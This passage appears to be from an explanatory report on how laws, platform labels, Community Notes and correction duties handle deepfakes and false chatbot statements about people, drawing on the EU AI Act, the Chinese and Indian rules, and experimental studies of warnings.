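If a file has no mark, a platform can ask the uploader whether it is AI-generated or run a detector. But a forger has a strong reason to lie, and detectors do badly on material from social media.

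### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The "provider", the company that supplies an AI tool, must make sure that software can recognise the tool's output as AI-made. The "deployer", whoever uses the tool under their own authority, must visibly disclose that a deepfake is artificial. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), tools already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

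In the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) accept that no single marking technique is good enough at present, so they normally ask companies to use both signed provenance metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and very short text gets no mark. Companies that sign the code must also keep existing marks in place. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, their terms of use must forbid customers from deliberately stripping metadata, though this will not deter someone who is already forging a murder confession.

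The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, 103 of them for the part on marking. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose chatbot Grok drew the face that strangers attached to Steven Grove's name, is not on the list, and neither are TikTok and Midjourney. The law still binds these three companies, but they must show compliance another way. Shared technology may matter as much as signatures, since a watermark is useless to a platform that cannot read it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on its transparency tools, which include the SynthID watermark.

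Providers must also give people a way to check for the marks, with a result that a person can read. The guidelines interpret "first exposure" here as the moment someone decides to verify an item. This part of Article 50 therefore does little for someone scrolling past the juror's video, but it helps the juror's sister, who wants to know within the hour whether an AI tool made the video.

The Commission defines deepfakes broadly, and its definition includes invented people who look real. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone, so a user who only asked an AI tool to sharpen a frame of Alex Pretti's killing made a deepfake when the tool added a gun. Colour correction and noise removal normally don't count, because they barely change what people think the picture shows.

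Article 50's labelling rules are weaker for fabricated text. Deployers have to label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and they are exempt if somebody has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot's answer to a single user is not published text. When ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer, the user would have known that he was talking to a machine, but Article 50 did not require a warning on the accusation.

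### Does an anonymous poster have to label anything?

A fake confession is likely to be posted by an individual with an anonymous account, and the Commission's guidelines do not require that person to label it. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The draft guidelines were stricter. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, understood them to mean that an individual might have to label a publicly shared deepfake on a matter of public interest.

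There is a good argument for the stricter reading. European data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal activity, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer could not use it after writing about her colleagues on a public web page, because an unlimited number of people could read what she wrote. A deepfake on an open social media account is at least as public. But the AI Act's exemption uses different words, and regulators could hardly police every joke that private users post. The guidelines do not bind the court, which may still decide that the exemption is narrower.

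Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so the exemption would not protect the maker of an account like Babydoll Archi if the account brought him a steady income. Public authorities are deployers too, even outside the EU, if they post deepfakes on the open internet. The White House would therefore have to label its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears if it posted the picture today, though a European regulator is unlikely to fine it for failing to do so. An official defended the picture as a meme, but satire still requires disclosure, in a lighter form if viewers can plainly see that it is satire.

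The guidelines do not treat a news outlet that merely republishes someone else's deepfake, or a platform that hosts it, as a deployer. The Taiwanese outlets that ran the old image of Nicolás Maduro in his cell would therefore have had no duty under Article 50 even if they had been European. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and under the Digital Services Act the largest platforms can choose prominent labels as one way to reduce the risks they create, so labelling by those who pass a deepfake on is mostly voluntary. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label.

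Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken Article 50 may complain to the national authority, so a cousin needs no mandate to complain on behalf of a patient in a coma. But the complaint will fail if the poster is exempt or cannot be identified.

### China and India put the platform in charge

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to private users as well as companies. A person who posts AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must also check the file, and the wording of the label depends on what it finds:

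- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the label states this as a fact.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the content as AI-made, the label says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI mark or other traces of generation, the label describes the content as suspected of being AI-made.

Only the "suspected" grade can catch a forger who removes the metadata and doesn't disclose the fabrication, but it also does the most harm when it is wrong. On a platform as busy as YouTube, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would label nearly 200,000 of them "suspected" each day. A prisoner's real recording of a beating could be one of them. "Suspected" is more honest than a flat "AI-generated", but it would still help a guard who wants people to doubt the recording.

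The rules also have a gap at the point where content is generated. A customer can ask an AI tool for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company then has to keep a record for at least six months. That record could identify a forger if the family finds the fake and the police ask for the record while the company still has it, but Sanchi's family needed four years.

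India introduced its labelling duties on 20 February 2026, in the same amendments that cut its removal deadlines. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether an item is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the item if it is. AI tools must attach a lasting identifier where feasible. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label fill a tenth of the picture. Asking uploaders mostly produces labels on honest people's content. The man who ran Babydoll Archi wanted followers to think that she existed, so he would have answered "no", and a label would have depended on the platform's check.

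| | AI tool must mark the file | Private uploader must declare | Platform must label |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | No, on the Commission's reading | No, but the largest platforms may do it to reduce risk |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, in three grades |
| India | Yes, where feasible | Yes, on large platforms | Yes, on large platforms |

The Chinese and Indian designs are clearly better than the European one for a fake made by an anonymous individual, because they do not rely on the forger alone. But they work only as well as the platform's own checks.

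### How often platforms label fakes

In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% correctly. Google and Meta failed to label some content from their own AI tools, even though they control every step for that content. By the formula above, four steps that each worked about 74% of the time would give the same 30% rate.

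The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month. It uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with the signed provenance record still attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

Both tests were easier than real life, because nobody had tried to remove the marks. They also predate Article 50. Better marking since then should raise the first factor in the formula, but the AI Act has not changed what platforms must do with the marks. Meta has labelled AI content since 2024, and Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents its signature as a continuation of that work. California, by contrast, will require large platforms to show users provenance data from January 2027, under a 2025 amendment.

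Platforms also mistakenly label real photographs as AI-made. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to offend photographers but also less likely to alert viewers to a fake.

Timing matters for labels as it does for removal. The White House picture of Levy Armstrong had a disclaimer on X a week after her arrest. If X users had added it only then, and the post's views had a half-life of 12 hours, about one view in 16,000 would have come after the disclaimer.

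### Warned viewers still believed the confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested what happens when viewers see a label before they watch the video. They used deepfake confessions, which makes their study unusually relevant to the man in jail.

Their first experiment had 175 American participants, who read a short introduction to a fictional local official, John Carter. One group then saw a warning that the video they were about to watch had been flagged as a deepfake, followed by a one-minute deepfake in which Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. The control group got no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 for "impossible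 to say".

A fake confession is not evidence, so the warned group's average should have been close to the control group's. It was 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the control group. Warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

The second experiment, with 275 participants, added viewers who got no warning, viewers who got a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and viewers who saw a genuine recording of an actor with the same script.

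| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Control video, confession inaudible | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 0.62 |
| Genuine video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Genuine video, generic warning | 1.49 |
| Genuine video, false warning that it was a deepfake | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the fake raised the rating by 2.43 points over the control group. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%. That substantial benefit is a good reason to want a label on the jail video. But a defence lawyer would still have to worry about roughly the remaining 37%, even if the label had been there from the start. These shares are rough, since each group had only 34 to 48 people.

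The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, replaced the bribe with a fictional vegan influencer who admits that someone saw her eating meat, and used a newer, fully generated fake. Warned viewers of the fake averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the genuine video without a warning. This experiment had no control group, so it can show only that the warned viewers were still above the neutral midpoint.

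Many viewers who believed the warning still relied on the video. Across the three experiments, 129 people got a warning, watched the fake and then agreed that it was fake. Of these, 64 still gave the video as a reason for thinking the person guilty. Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when false information goes on affecting people's judgement after they learn that it is false.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake. When explaining why, 32 of them pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 22 mentioned the warning. If viewers trust their own eyes more than the label, labels may become less convincing as the flaws disappear.

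### The fictional setting

Clark and Lewandowsky's main objection to their own findings is that John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. People readily conclude that a film character is a murderer, although they know the film is made up. Some participants may likewise have treated the confession as part of the story they were meant to judge. The study cannot rule this out, but Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations.

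The objection is serious, but it probably affects the size of the result more than its direction. Viewers who know only Carter's confession have little else to judge him by, whereas jurors in a real trial hear witnesses, and friends of the accused already have an opinion of him. But most strangers who come across the jail video online will know as little about the man in it as the participants knew about Carter.

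The same results show how a label can be abused. When the researchers falsely flagged the genuine confession as a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. In the third experiment, the corresponding drop, from 2.00 to 1.56, was too small to distinguish from chance. An official who persuades a platform to label a real recording of his misconduct as a deepfake would therefore probably benefit. The advantage a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake is known as the liar's dividend, and it gives platforms a reason to require evidence before they grant a request for a label.

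### A fake witness

A forger can make a video in which an invented witness accuses an absent person. Likeness laws such as the Danish bill would not help the accused, because the video does not imitate them, and YouTube's search would not find the video, because their face is not in it. Article 50 does cover such a video if a deployer made it, since the Commission's definition includes realistic people who don't exist.

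Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of accusation in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast claiming she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. Whittaker does not appear in the video. Some viewers got a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false", which is stronger than an AI label alone.

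The warning reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. This evidence is firmer than Clark and Lewandowsky's because each group had about 250 people, though the setting is again fictional.

Spearing and colleagues had also expected viewers to trust the witness less if she had an Indian accent instead of a British one, but viewers trusted her more. The researchers suspect that British viewers hear the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is their own. If so, a fake in a foreign accent or dialect may fool people who would have caught it in their own.

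In a second experiment with another 1,250 people, a voice-over introduced the fake witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Viewers believed her less when she had the bad reputation, but the bad reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect. The warning made more difference when she seemed respectable, presumably because viewers who distrusted her already believed her less.

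This would be a poor tactic for a representative to copy, because the woman in a fake video may have a real person's face, and attacking her character would harm that person too.

Research on the continued influence effect suggests that it would be better to give people another explanation of what happened. A retraction leaves a gap in their mental account of events, and they tend to fill it with the false explanation again if nobody offers a different one. In the study, nobody told viewers who had really been driving. The juror's sister can offer the hotel log, which gives people a different account of where the juror was that evening. A label has no room for such an account, and none of these experiments tested a warning that included one.

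### The wording of the label

In both studies, a warning interrupted participants before the video began, whereas real labels are usually a line of small type underneath. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels of that kind on 7,579 Americans in late 2023, using misleading AI images that had actually circulated. Each person saw one post, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its main claim.

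Every label reduced belief, but not by much. In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), enough to move an average viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a notice that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34, enough to move an average viewer to about the 37th percentile.

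Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning, by comparison, lowered the guilt rating by about one standard deviation. The studies used different material and asked different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but an unmissable warning probably works better than a discreet one. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had not noticed the label at first, even though the screen showed only one post.

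The "AI-Generated" label had no measurable effect on people's intention to share the post, although the three labels that did not mention AI reduced it in the first experiment. People seem willing to share a picture they know is artificial, perhaps because it is funny or supports their side. Sharing creates copies, and a screenshot of a picture does not include a label that the platform displays beside it. A label inside the picture remains unless somebody crops it out.

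The study is limited because it relied on what people said they would do. Everyone also saw the image, so the study can show how much a label helps but not how much the image still influences people who see the label.

A representative who asks a platform for a label should therefore ask for one that says what is false about the image. For the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong, that could be "Altered: the original photograph shows her calm". "AI-generated" is also true of that photograph, but it is equally true of an innocent picture that someone has retouched. Few platforms let people choose a label's wording today.

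Combining coverage, timing and effect gives a rough idea of what labels achieve:

influence removed = share of fakes labelled × share of views after the label × share of the effect the label removes

If labels covered 30% of such fakes, Indicator's figure, from the moment of upload, and each label reduced a fake's influence by 63%, as the warning did in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, labels would remove about 19% of the fakes' total influence. If the labels appeared a day after upload and views had a half-life of 12 hours, they would remove about 5%. Both results are probably too high, because real labels are less prominent than the warning in that experiment. Improving the coverage and speed of labels would help absent people more than further refining their wording.

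### Posts without a label

Viewers who get used to seeing labels on fakes may also conclude that an unlabelled video is genuine. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the ones without warnings. Wittenberg and colleagues discuss this risk for AI images but did not test it.

A missing label is weak evidence that a clip is genuine unless platforms label most fakes. Suppose one clip in ten about a famous trial is fake, and platforms label 30% of the fakes and none of the genuine clips. The chance that an unlabelled clip is fake is then 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%, not much lower than the original 10%. If platforms labelled 90% of fakes, the chance would fall to 1.1%, and trusting unlabelled clips would be fairly sensible. Partial labelling is most dangerous when viewers treat it as complete. Every label the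 platform put on other people's fakes would then make the juror's video, made with an unmarked tool, more believable.

Warnings can also have the opposite effect and make people too distrustful. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a generic reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for both the genuine and the false confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, viewers warned about the podcast video also trusted the voice-over less.

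Representatives rely on genuine recordings, so general distrust of recordings hurts them. Levy Armstrong's husband could answer the White House because people believed his video of the arrest. A deepfake warning on every news clip would have made people doubt his video as well as the forgery.

### A label on a picture of the dead

In October 2025, AI pictures spread that showed the singer Dolly Parton gravely ill in hospital, one of them with the singer Reba McEntire at her side. They seemed plausible because Parton had recently postponed concerts in Las Vegas over her health and her sister had asked fans to pray for her. Where a picture had an AI label, viewers could learn from it only that the picture was not a photograph, but fans wanted to know whether Parton was dying. On 8 October she answered them herself in a video, making it clear that she was not dead yet and joking about the McEntire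 picture.

If the same pictures had appeared after a singer's death, nobody could have given that answer. The hospital stay might have been real, and a label would not show whether the visitor at the bedside, the tubes or the look of pain had been invented. Her family would probably also object that a stranger had made a spectacle of her death, and an honest label would not make them feel better about that.

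For people who have died, the label may be one of the few protections left in the EU. The Commission's guidelines apply EU data protection law only to deepfakes of living people, but the duty to label applies whether or not the person shown is alive. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor needs only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the film. Under the guidelines, a label does not make an otherwise unlawful deepfake lawful, so a dead person's family in Germany could still rely on German protection of dignity.

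An "AI-generated" label would have been accurate but almost useless in Alex Pretti's case because, like Google's watermark, it could not distinguish a harmless enhancement from an invented gun. A useful label would have stated that he was holding a phone, and someone would have had to persuade the platform to add it.

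## Making publishers, platforms and AI companies correct the record

Unlike most labels, a correction gives people the true facts, and it is more convincing when it comes from whoever spread the false claim. A correction duty is a publisher's legal or professional duty to correct a false statement it has published. American newspapers have been subject to retraction statutes since the nineteenth century. Social networks leave most corrections to volunteers, and courts have only begun to decide what AI companies owe the people their chatbots describe. Many correction duties begin only when the depicted person complains, which an absent person may be unable to do promptly.

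### Retraction demands and press complaints

Suppose a Californian newspaper mistakes the fake video of the juror for a real one and reports it on the first of her 12 days in the hotel. Section 48a of California's Civil Code reduces what the paper may have to pay if it corrects the story, but does not oblige it to do so. Within 20 days of learning of the story, the juror must send the paper a written demand that identifies the false statements. The paper then has three weeks to publish a correction about as prominently as the original. If it does, or if she does not send the demand in time, she can recover only provable financial losses, such as those from losing a job. Otherwise she can also claim for her damaged reputation and hurt feelings. Most private people cannot prove a financial loss, so missing the 20-day deadline can make a lawsuit pointless.

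The 20 days start when she learns of the story. This suits an absent person better than the one-year limit for suing, which can expire before the person knows about the story. But the process is slow. If the juror first hears of the story on day 12, she has until day 32 to send her demand, and the correction might not appear until day 53. A lawyer with authority to act for her could send the demand on day 1, but the paper would still have until day 22 to publish the correction, ten days after she gets home.

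Texas's 2013 statute is clearer about representatives, allowing an authorised lawyer or agent to sign the request for a correction. It also covers people who post online. The publisher has 30 days to respond. Someone who waits more than 90 days after learning of the statement to make the request loses any claim to punitive damages.

In England, a publisher that accepts it was wrong can make an "offer of amends" under the Defamation Act 1996. This is a written offer to correct the statement, apologise and pay compensation, and the publisher must make it before serving a defence. If the claimant accepts, the case ends, and a judge sets the compensation if the two sides cannot agree. Judges usually reduce the sum to reward the publisher for making the offer, and the reduction was half in the actor Jimmy Nail's case over a *News of the World* article. If the claimant refuses, the offer becomes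 a defence unless the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement was about the claimant and was both false and defamatory. If the claimant is in a coma, the offer must wait until a court lets another person accept or refuse it.

Press codes are the easiest route for an outsider to use. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces a code that covers most British national newspapers. The code forbids inaccurate or misleading text and images, and it requires members to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Any reader may complain about a significant inaccuracy, though IPSO will consider the position of the person most closely involved. The complaint must normally arrive within four months of publication, or within a year if the article is still online. A prisoner serving five years could miss both deadlines, but a stranger could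 still complain in time. IPSO can dictate the wording and position of a correction but does not award damages when it upholds a complaint. A few large titles, including *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, handle complaints themselves.

| Rule | What starts it | Can it start without the depicted person? | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's retraction statute | A written demand, within 20 days of learning of the story | Only through somebody with authority to act | Three weeks |
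| Texas' 2013 statute | A signed request | Yes, if an authorised lawyer or agent signs | 30 days |
| English offer of amends | The publisher's decision, usually after a complaint | The publisher can offer, but the claimant must accept | As the two sides agree |
| IPSO's code | The publisher's own discovery, or a complaint | Yes | "Promptly" |

Under a rule like IPSO's, any reader who had seen the fact-checks could have complained when several Taiwanese outlets showed an invented solitary cell for Nicolás Maduro as real. Such a rule would also help the family of Alex Pretti, who have no leverage under a retraction statute because the dead cannot sue for libel.

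### How a Community Note comes to be shown

X's main system of correction is Community Notes. Volunteers write a short note on a post they think misleading, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

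The formula chooses the values that best fit all the ratings and separates out support that comes only from one political side. The basic threshold for display is then a helpfulness score of 0.4.

In a simplified example, a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the overall average is 0.3, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. A note has 100 raters, 90 from one camp. If 90% of that camp and 10% of the other like the note, 82 people approve, but its slant comes out at 0.4 and its helpfulness at only 0.2, so it stays hidden. If 80% of each camp like it, only 80 people approve, but its helpfulness is 0.5 and X displays it.

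This protects an absent person from notes written by a hostile crowd. But it also makes a picture like the one of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears hard to correct, because a note needs support from people who normally side with the White House. Between September 2025 and March 2026, only 5.7% of human-written notes on political subjects were displayed, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

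There is also a gap for people whose genuine recordings others call fake. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that X never gives "helpful" status to a note that describes a post as accurate. If a guard's friends call a prisoner's real video of a beating AI-made, the prisoner's supporters cannot put a confirming note under the video and have to get a note onto each post that calls it fake.

### What a note arrives too late to prevent

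*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) is a study of 237,677 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Later measurements include *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025); *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which covers health claims; and the R Street Institute's seven months of data.

| Measurement | Typical (median) delay | What happens to notes |
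|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues, 2022–24 | 18.1 hours from post to displayed note | 10.1% displayed |
| *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* | 15.3 hours from post to first helpful note | – |
| *Beyond the Crowd*, health posts | 10.4 hours until someone writes a note, then 7.2 for the rating | 87.9% never get enough votes |
| R Street Institute, 2025–26 | About 6 hours from writing to verdict | 8.9% of human-written and 18.0% of AI-written notes displayed |

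Average delays are much longer, because some notes reach posts that are weeks old. Fortune (2025) reported an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. Coverage can also be poor in emergencies. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that only 10% of a sample of popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 got a visible note.

Chuai and colleagues found that posts with displayed notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If that is the half-life, 82% of reposts have happened by hour 15.3, when the note appears. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports a similar figure from a direct count, 80% after 16 hours. Views accumulate faster than reposts, and assuming the median tweet's half-life of 79.5 minutes, more than 99.9% of views come before the note.

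Notes do reduce sharing after they appear. Chuai and colleagues matched posts whose notes X displayed with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and found that displayed notes cut later reposts by 62% on average. The effect was weaker for accounts with many followers (56%) than for smaller ones (69%). Applied to the 18% of reposts still to come when a note appears, the average effect prevents about 11% of the total. If somebody wrote the note within an hour and raters approved it six hours later, it would prevent about 29%. The reduction in views is probably smaller, since a note discourages people from sharing a post more than it keeps them from seeing it.

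AI could close part of that gap. Since late 2025, X has let automated accounts write notes, which human volunteers still rate. The R Street Institute found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for every note displayed, compared with 908 for human writers, which is useful because raters are scarce. By 5 May 2026, AI wrote almost 59% of the notes that users found helpful, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

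Every AI-written note in the R Street Institute's data cited at least one link, often to a news agency or a fact-checker. Most absent people have had no press coverage, so a note about them would have nothing to cite unless a representative first publishes the evidence. The juror's sister, for example, should put the hotel log on a public page, or get a fact-checker to publish it, before she asks for a note.

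One good note can also cover many copies, because X can show a note about an image or video on other posts with the same media. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tested whether notes on written claims on X could also be matched to posts on Bluesky. Of 340 claims that received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Nearly half of the 916 matching posts appeared when a note already existed, so they could have carried a correction from the start. But only 72.6% of the matches their program made in a test were right, and a wrong match could put a correction about one person under a post about another.

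Meta's version is newer and smaller. In September 2025, Meta said it had published 6% of more than 15,000 submitted notes, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in*. The notes then operated only in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes* rules also exclude private posts and messages, where a rumour about a neighbour may do the most damage.

All of this can start without the depicted person, and a relative does not need authority to ask for a note. But nobody is obliged to provide one, so the platform breaks no promise if the volunteers are too busy or divided to write it.

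### Telling everyone who saw it

The campaign group Avaaz has proposed that platforms send a correction to every user who saw a false post. Facebook tried a limited version in April 2020, when it began showing messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful COVID-19 posts that it later removed.

X now alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that gets a note, once the note has been up for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). In July 2026 Musk said X would also send them direct messages. *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks* (Perez, 2025) reported that Meta began testing similar alerts in September 2025. People who only watched get no alert. If 2% of the 4.6 million views of the fake Maduro in white pyjamas had led to a like, reply or repost, at most 92,000 people would be alerted.

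Avaaz's wider version is unusually useful to absent people because it loses much less by being late. A note at hour 15 helps only people who have not yet seen the post, but a notice to past viewers could go out on day 12, when the juror comes home, if the platform still knows who watched. If it could identify 80% of them and a third of those read the notice, about 27% of the original audience would read the correction, whichever day it was sent.

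Such notices could also do harm. If Instagram had told Babydoll Archi's 1.4 million followers that she was a fake of Sanchi, it would have revealed Sanchi's identity to them. Platforms should therefore need consent from the depicted person or their representative before sending a notice, and the notice should never show the fake again. A mistaken notice would spread an error to every recipient at once, so a human fact-checker should confirm the facts first. Platforms would have to record who watched what, and for a sexual fake those records would be sensitive. These risks are reasons to limit the duty to serious accusations with a large audience, such as the invented murder confession, and to delete the viewing records soon after the notice goes out.

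### Pelosi, Buma and the limits of fact-checking

Correcting a false belief about someone does not always repair their reputation. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber, reports an experiment on this with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The experiment ran in three rounds over a week in 2021.

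Some participants saw a genuine political speech and others saw a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigration speech. One group read a fact-check that refuted the video's claims point by point straight after watching it, and another read general advice on spotting false news beforehand.

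Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians. The fact-check further lowered belief in the videos but did not undo the harm to the politicians' reputations. The advice had almost no effect. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought worse of her without finding it any more believable.

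The harm had largely faded by the end of the week, which is encouraging. But viewers could judge Pelosi and Buma by their long careers, and the statements were wildly out of character. A stranger who has heard of Steven Grove only as a killer has no earlier opinion of him to return to. The people in the experiment also didn't keep seeing the accusation in their feeds, as people do when a story goes viral.

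In a related experiment, however, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced, and sometimes removed, the damage that fake scandal videos did to an innocent politician. The results may differ because viewers held different things against the target. Evidence that no bribe was paid removes the reason for thinking someone corrupt, but viewers can still feel disgust at an ugly speech after learning that the politician never gave it. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar lingering effect among viewers who had read a warning before the video began. A correction for an absent person should therefore include the true account of events, and the person's own answer if anyone can obtain it.

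### Why people rarely hear what a chatbot says about them

A chatbot's false answer leaves no public post, and the user who reads it has little reason to contact the person it describes. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed only that customers were cancelling. The customers had read in Google's search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land, no government had ever sued the company. A man in jail has no customers who could alert him to a false claim in this way.

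Searching for AI fabrications about someone is slow. Suppose a chatbot invents a crime in 2% of its answers about a prisoner. If his wife asks ten times, she has an 18% chance of seeing the accusation, and she would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance. If 1,000 other people each ask once, about 20 will see it.

### The European duty of accuracy

The GDPR has three provisions that together come close to a correction duty for AI companies. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or rectify false data without delay. This duty applies even if nobody complains, and regulators can enforce it on their own initiative. Italy's regulator did so in 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT and then told OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used the service, ask for corrections. Article 16 lets people demand that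 false data about them be rectified, normally within a month. A third provision lets them have the use of disputed data restricted while the company checks its accuracy.

Under the GDPR's less well-known Article 19, a company that rectifies or erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This arguably includes users who read a false accusation, so the GDPR may already contain a version of Avaaz's proposal. An AI company that stores conversations could search them for a rare name like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but a search for "John Smith" would return thousands of unrelated conversations, and users may dislike a company searching their chats. No regulator appears to have ordered an AI company to notify users in this way yet.

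Holmen's case will test the duty of accuracy. ChatGPT falsely said that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third, and mixed in true details such as his home town. noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025, alleging a breach of Article 5. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model to stop producing such falsehoods. By June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead, and in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

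A false accusation is hard to correct because the model composes it afresh from billions of numerical settings, so there is no stored sentence for an engineer to edit. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain requests but not correct the information, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had once falsely called a convicted criminal. A block like this stops the chatbot from repeating the accusation, but it also stops it from saying that a prisoner won his appeal, and it affects everyone who shares his name.

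Letting the chatbot search the web works better for people who have accurate pages about them online. After ChatGPT gained web access, it stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen. But the underlying model may still produce the story when it answers without searching, so web search hides the error more than it corrects it.

The GDPR protects only living people, but it covers more than defamation law, which requires that someone other than the victim read the statement. Holmen, who had asked about himself, could therefore complain under the GDPR before anyone else received the same answer.

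### Chatbot defamation in court

American plaintiffs have had little success so far. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had soon realised that the answer was false, the service warned users about errors, and Walters could not show any damage. Georgia's retraction law would have barred him from punitive damages in any case, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. A representative who finds a false answer should therefore send the company a written demand for correction and keep a copy, as they would with a newspaper.

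The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the attack on the Capitol, and six months later sued Google for allegedly calling him a child rapist. He later dropped the Meta case, and the Google case went to court in Delaware, according to Claims Journal (2026). Wolf River filed its claim against Google in March 2025, and no court appears to have decided yet whether Google is liable.

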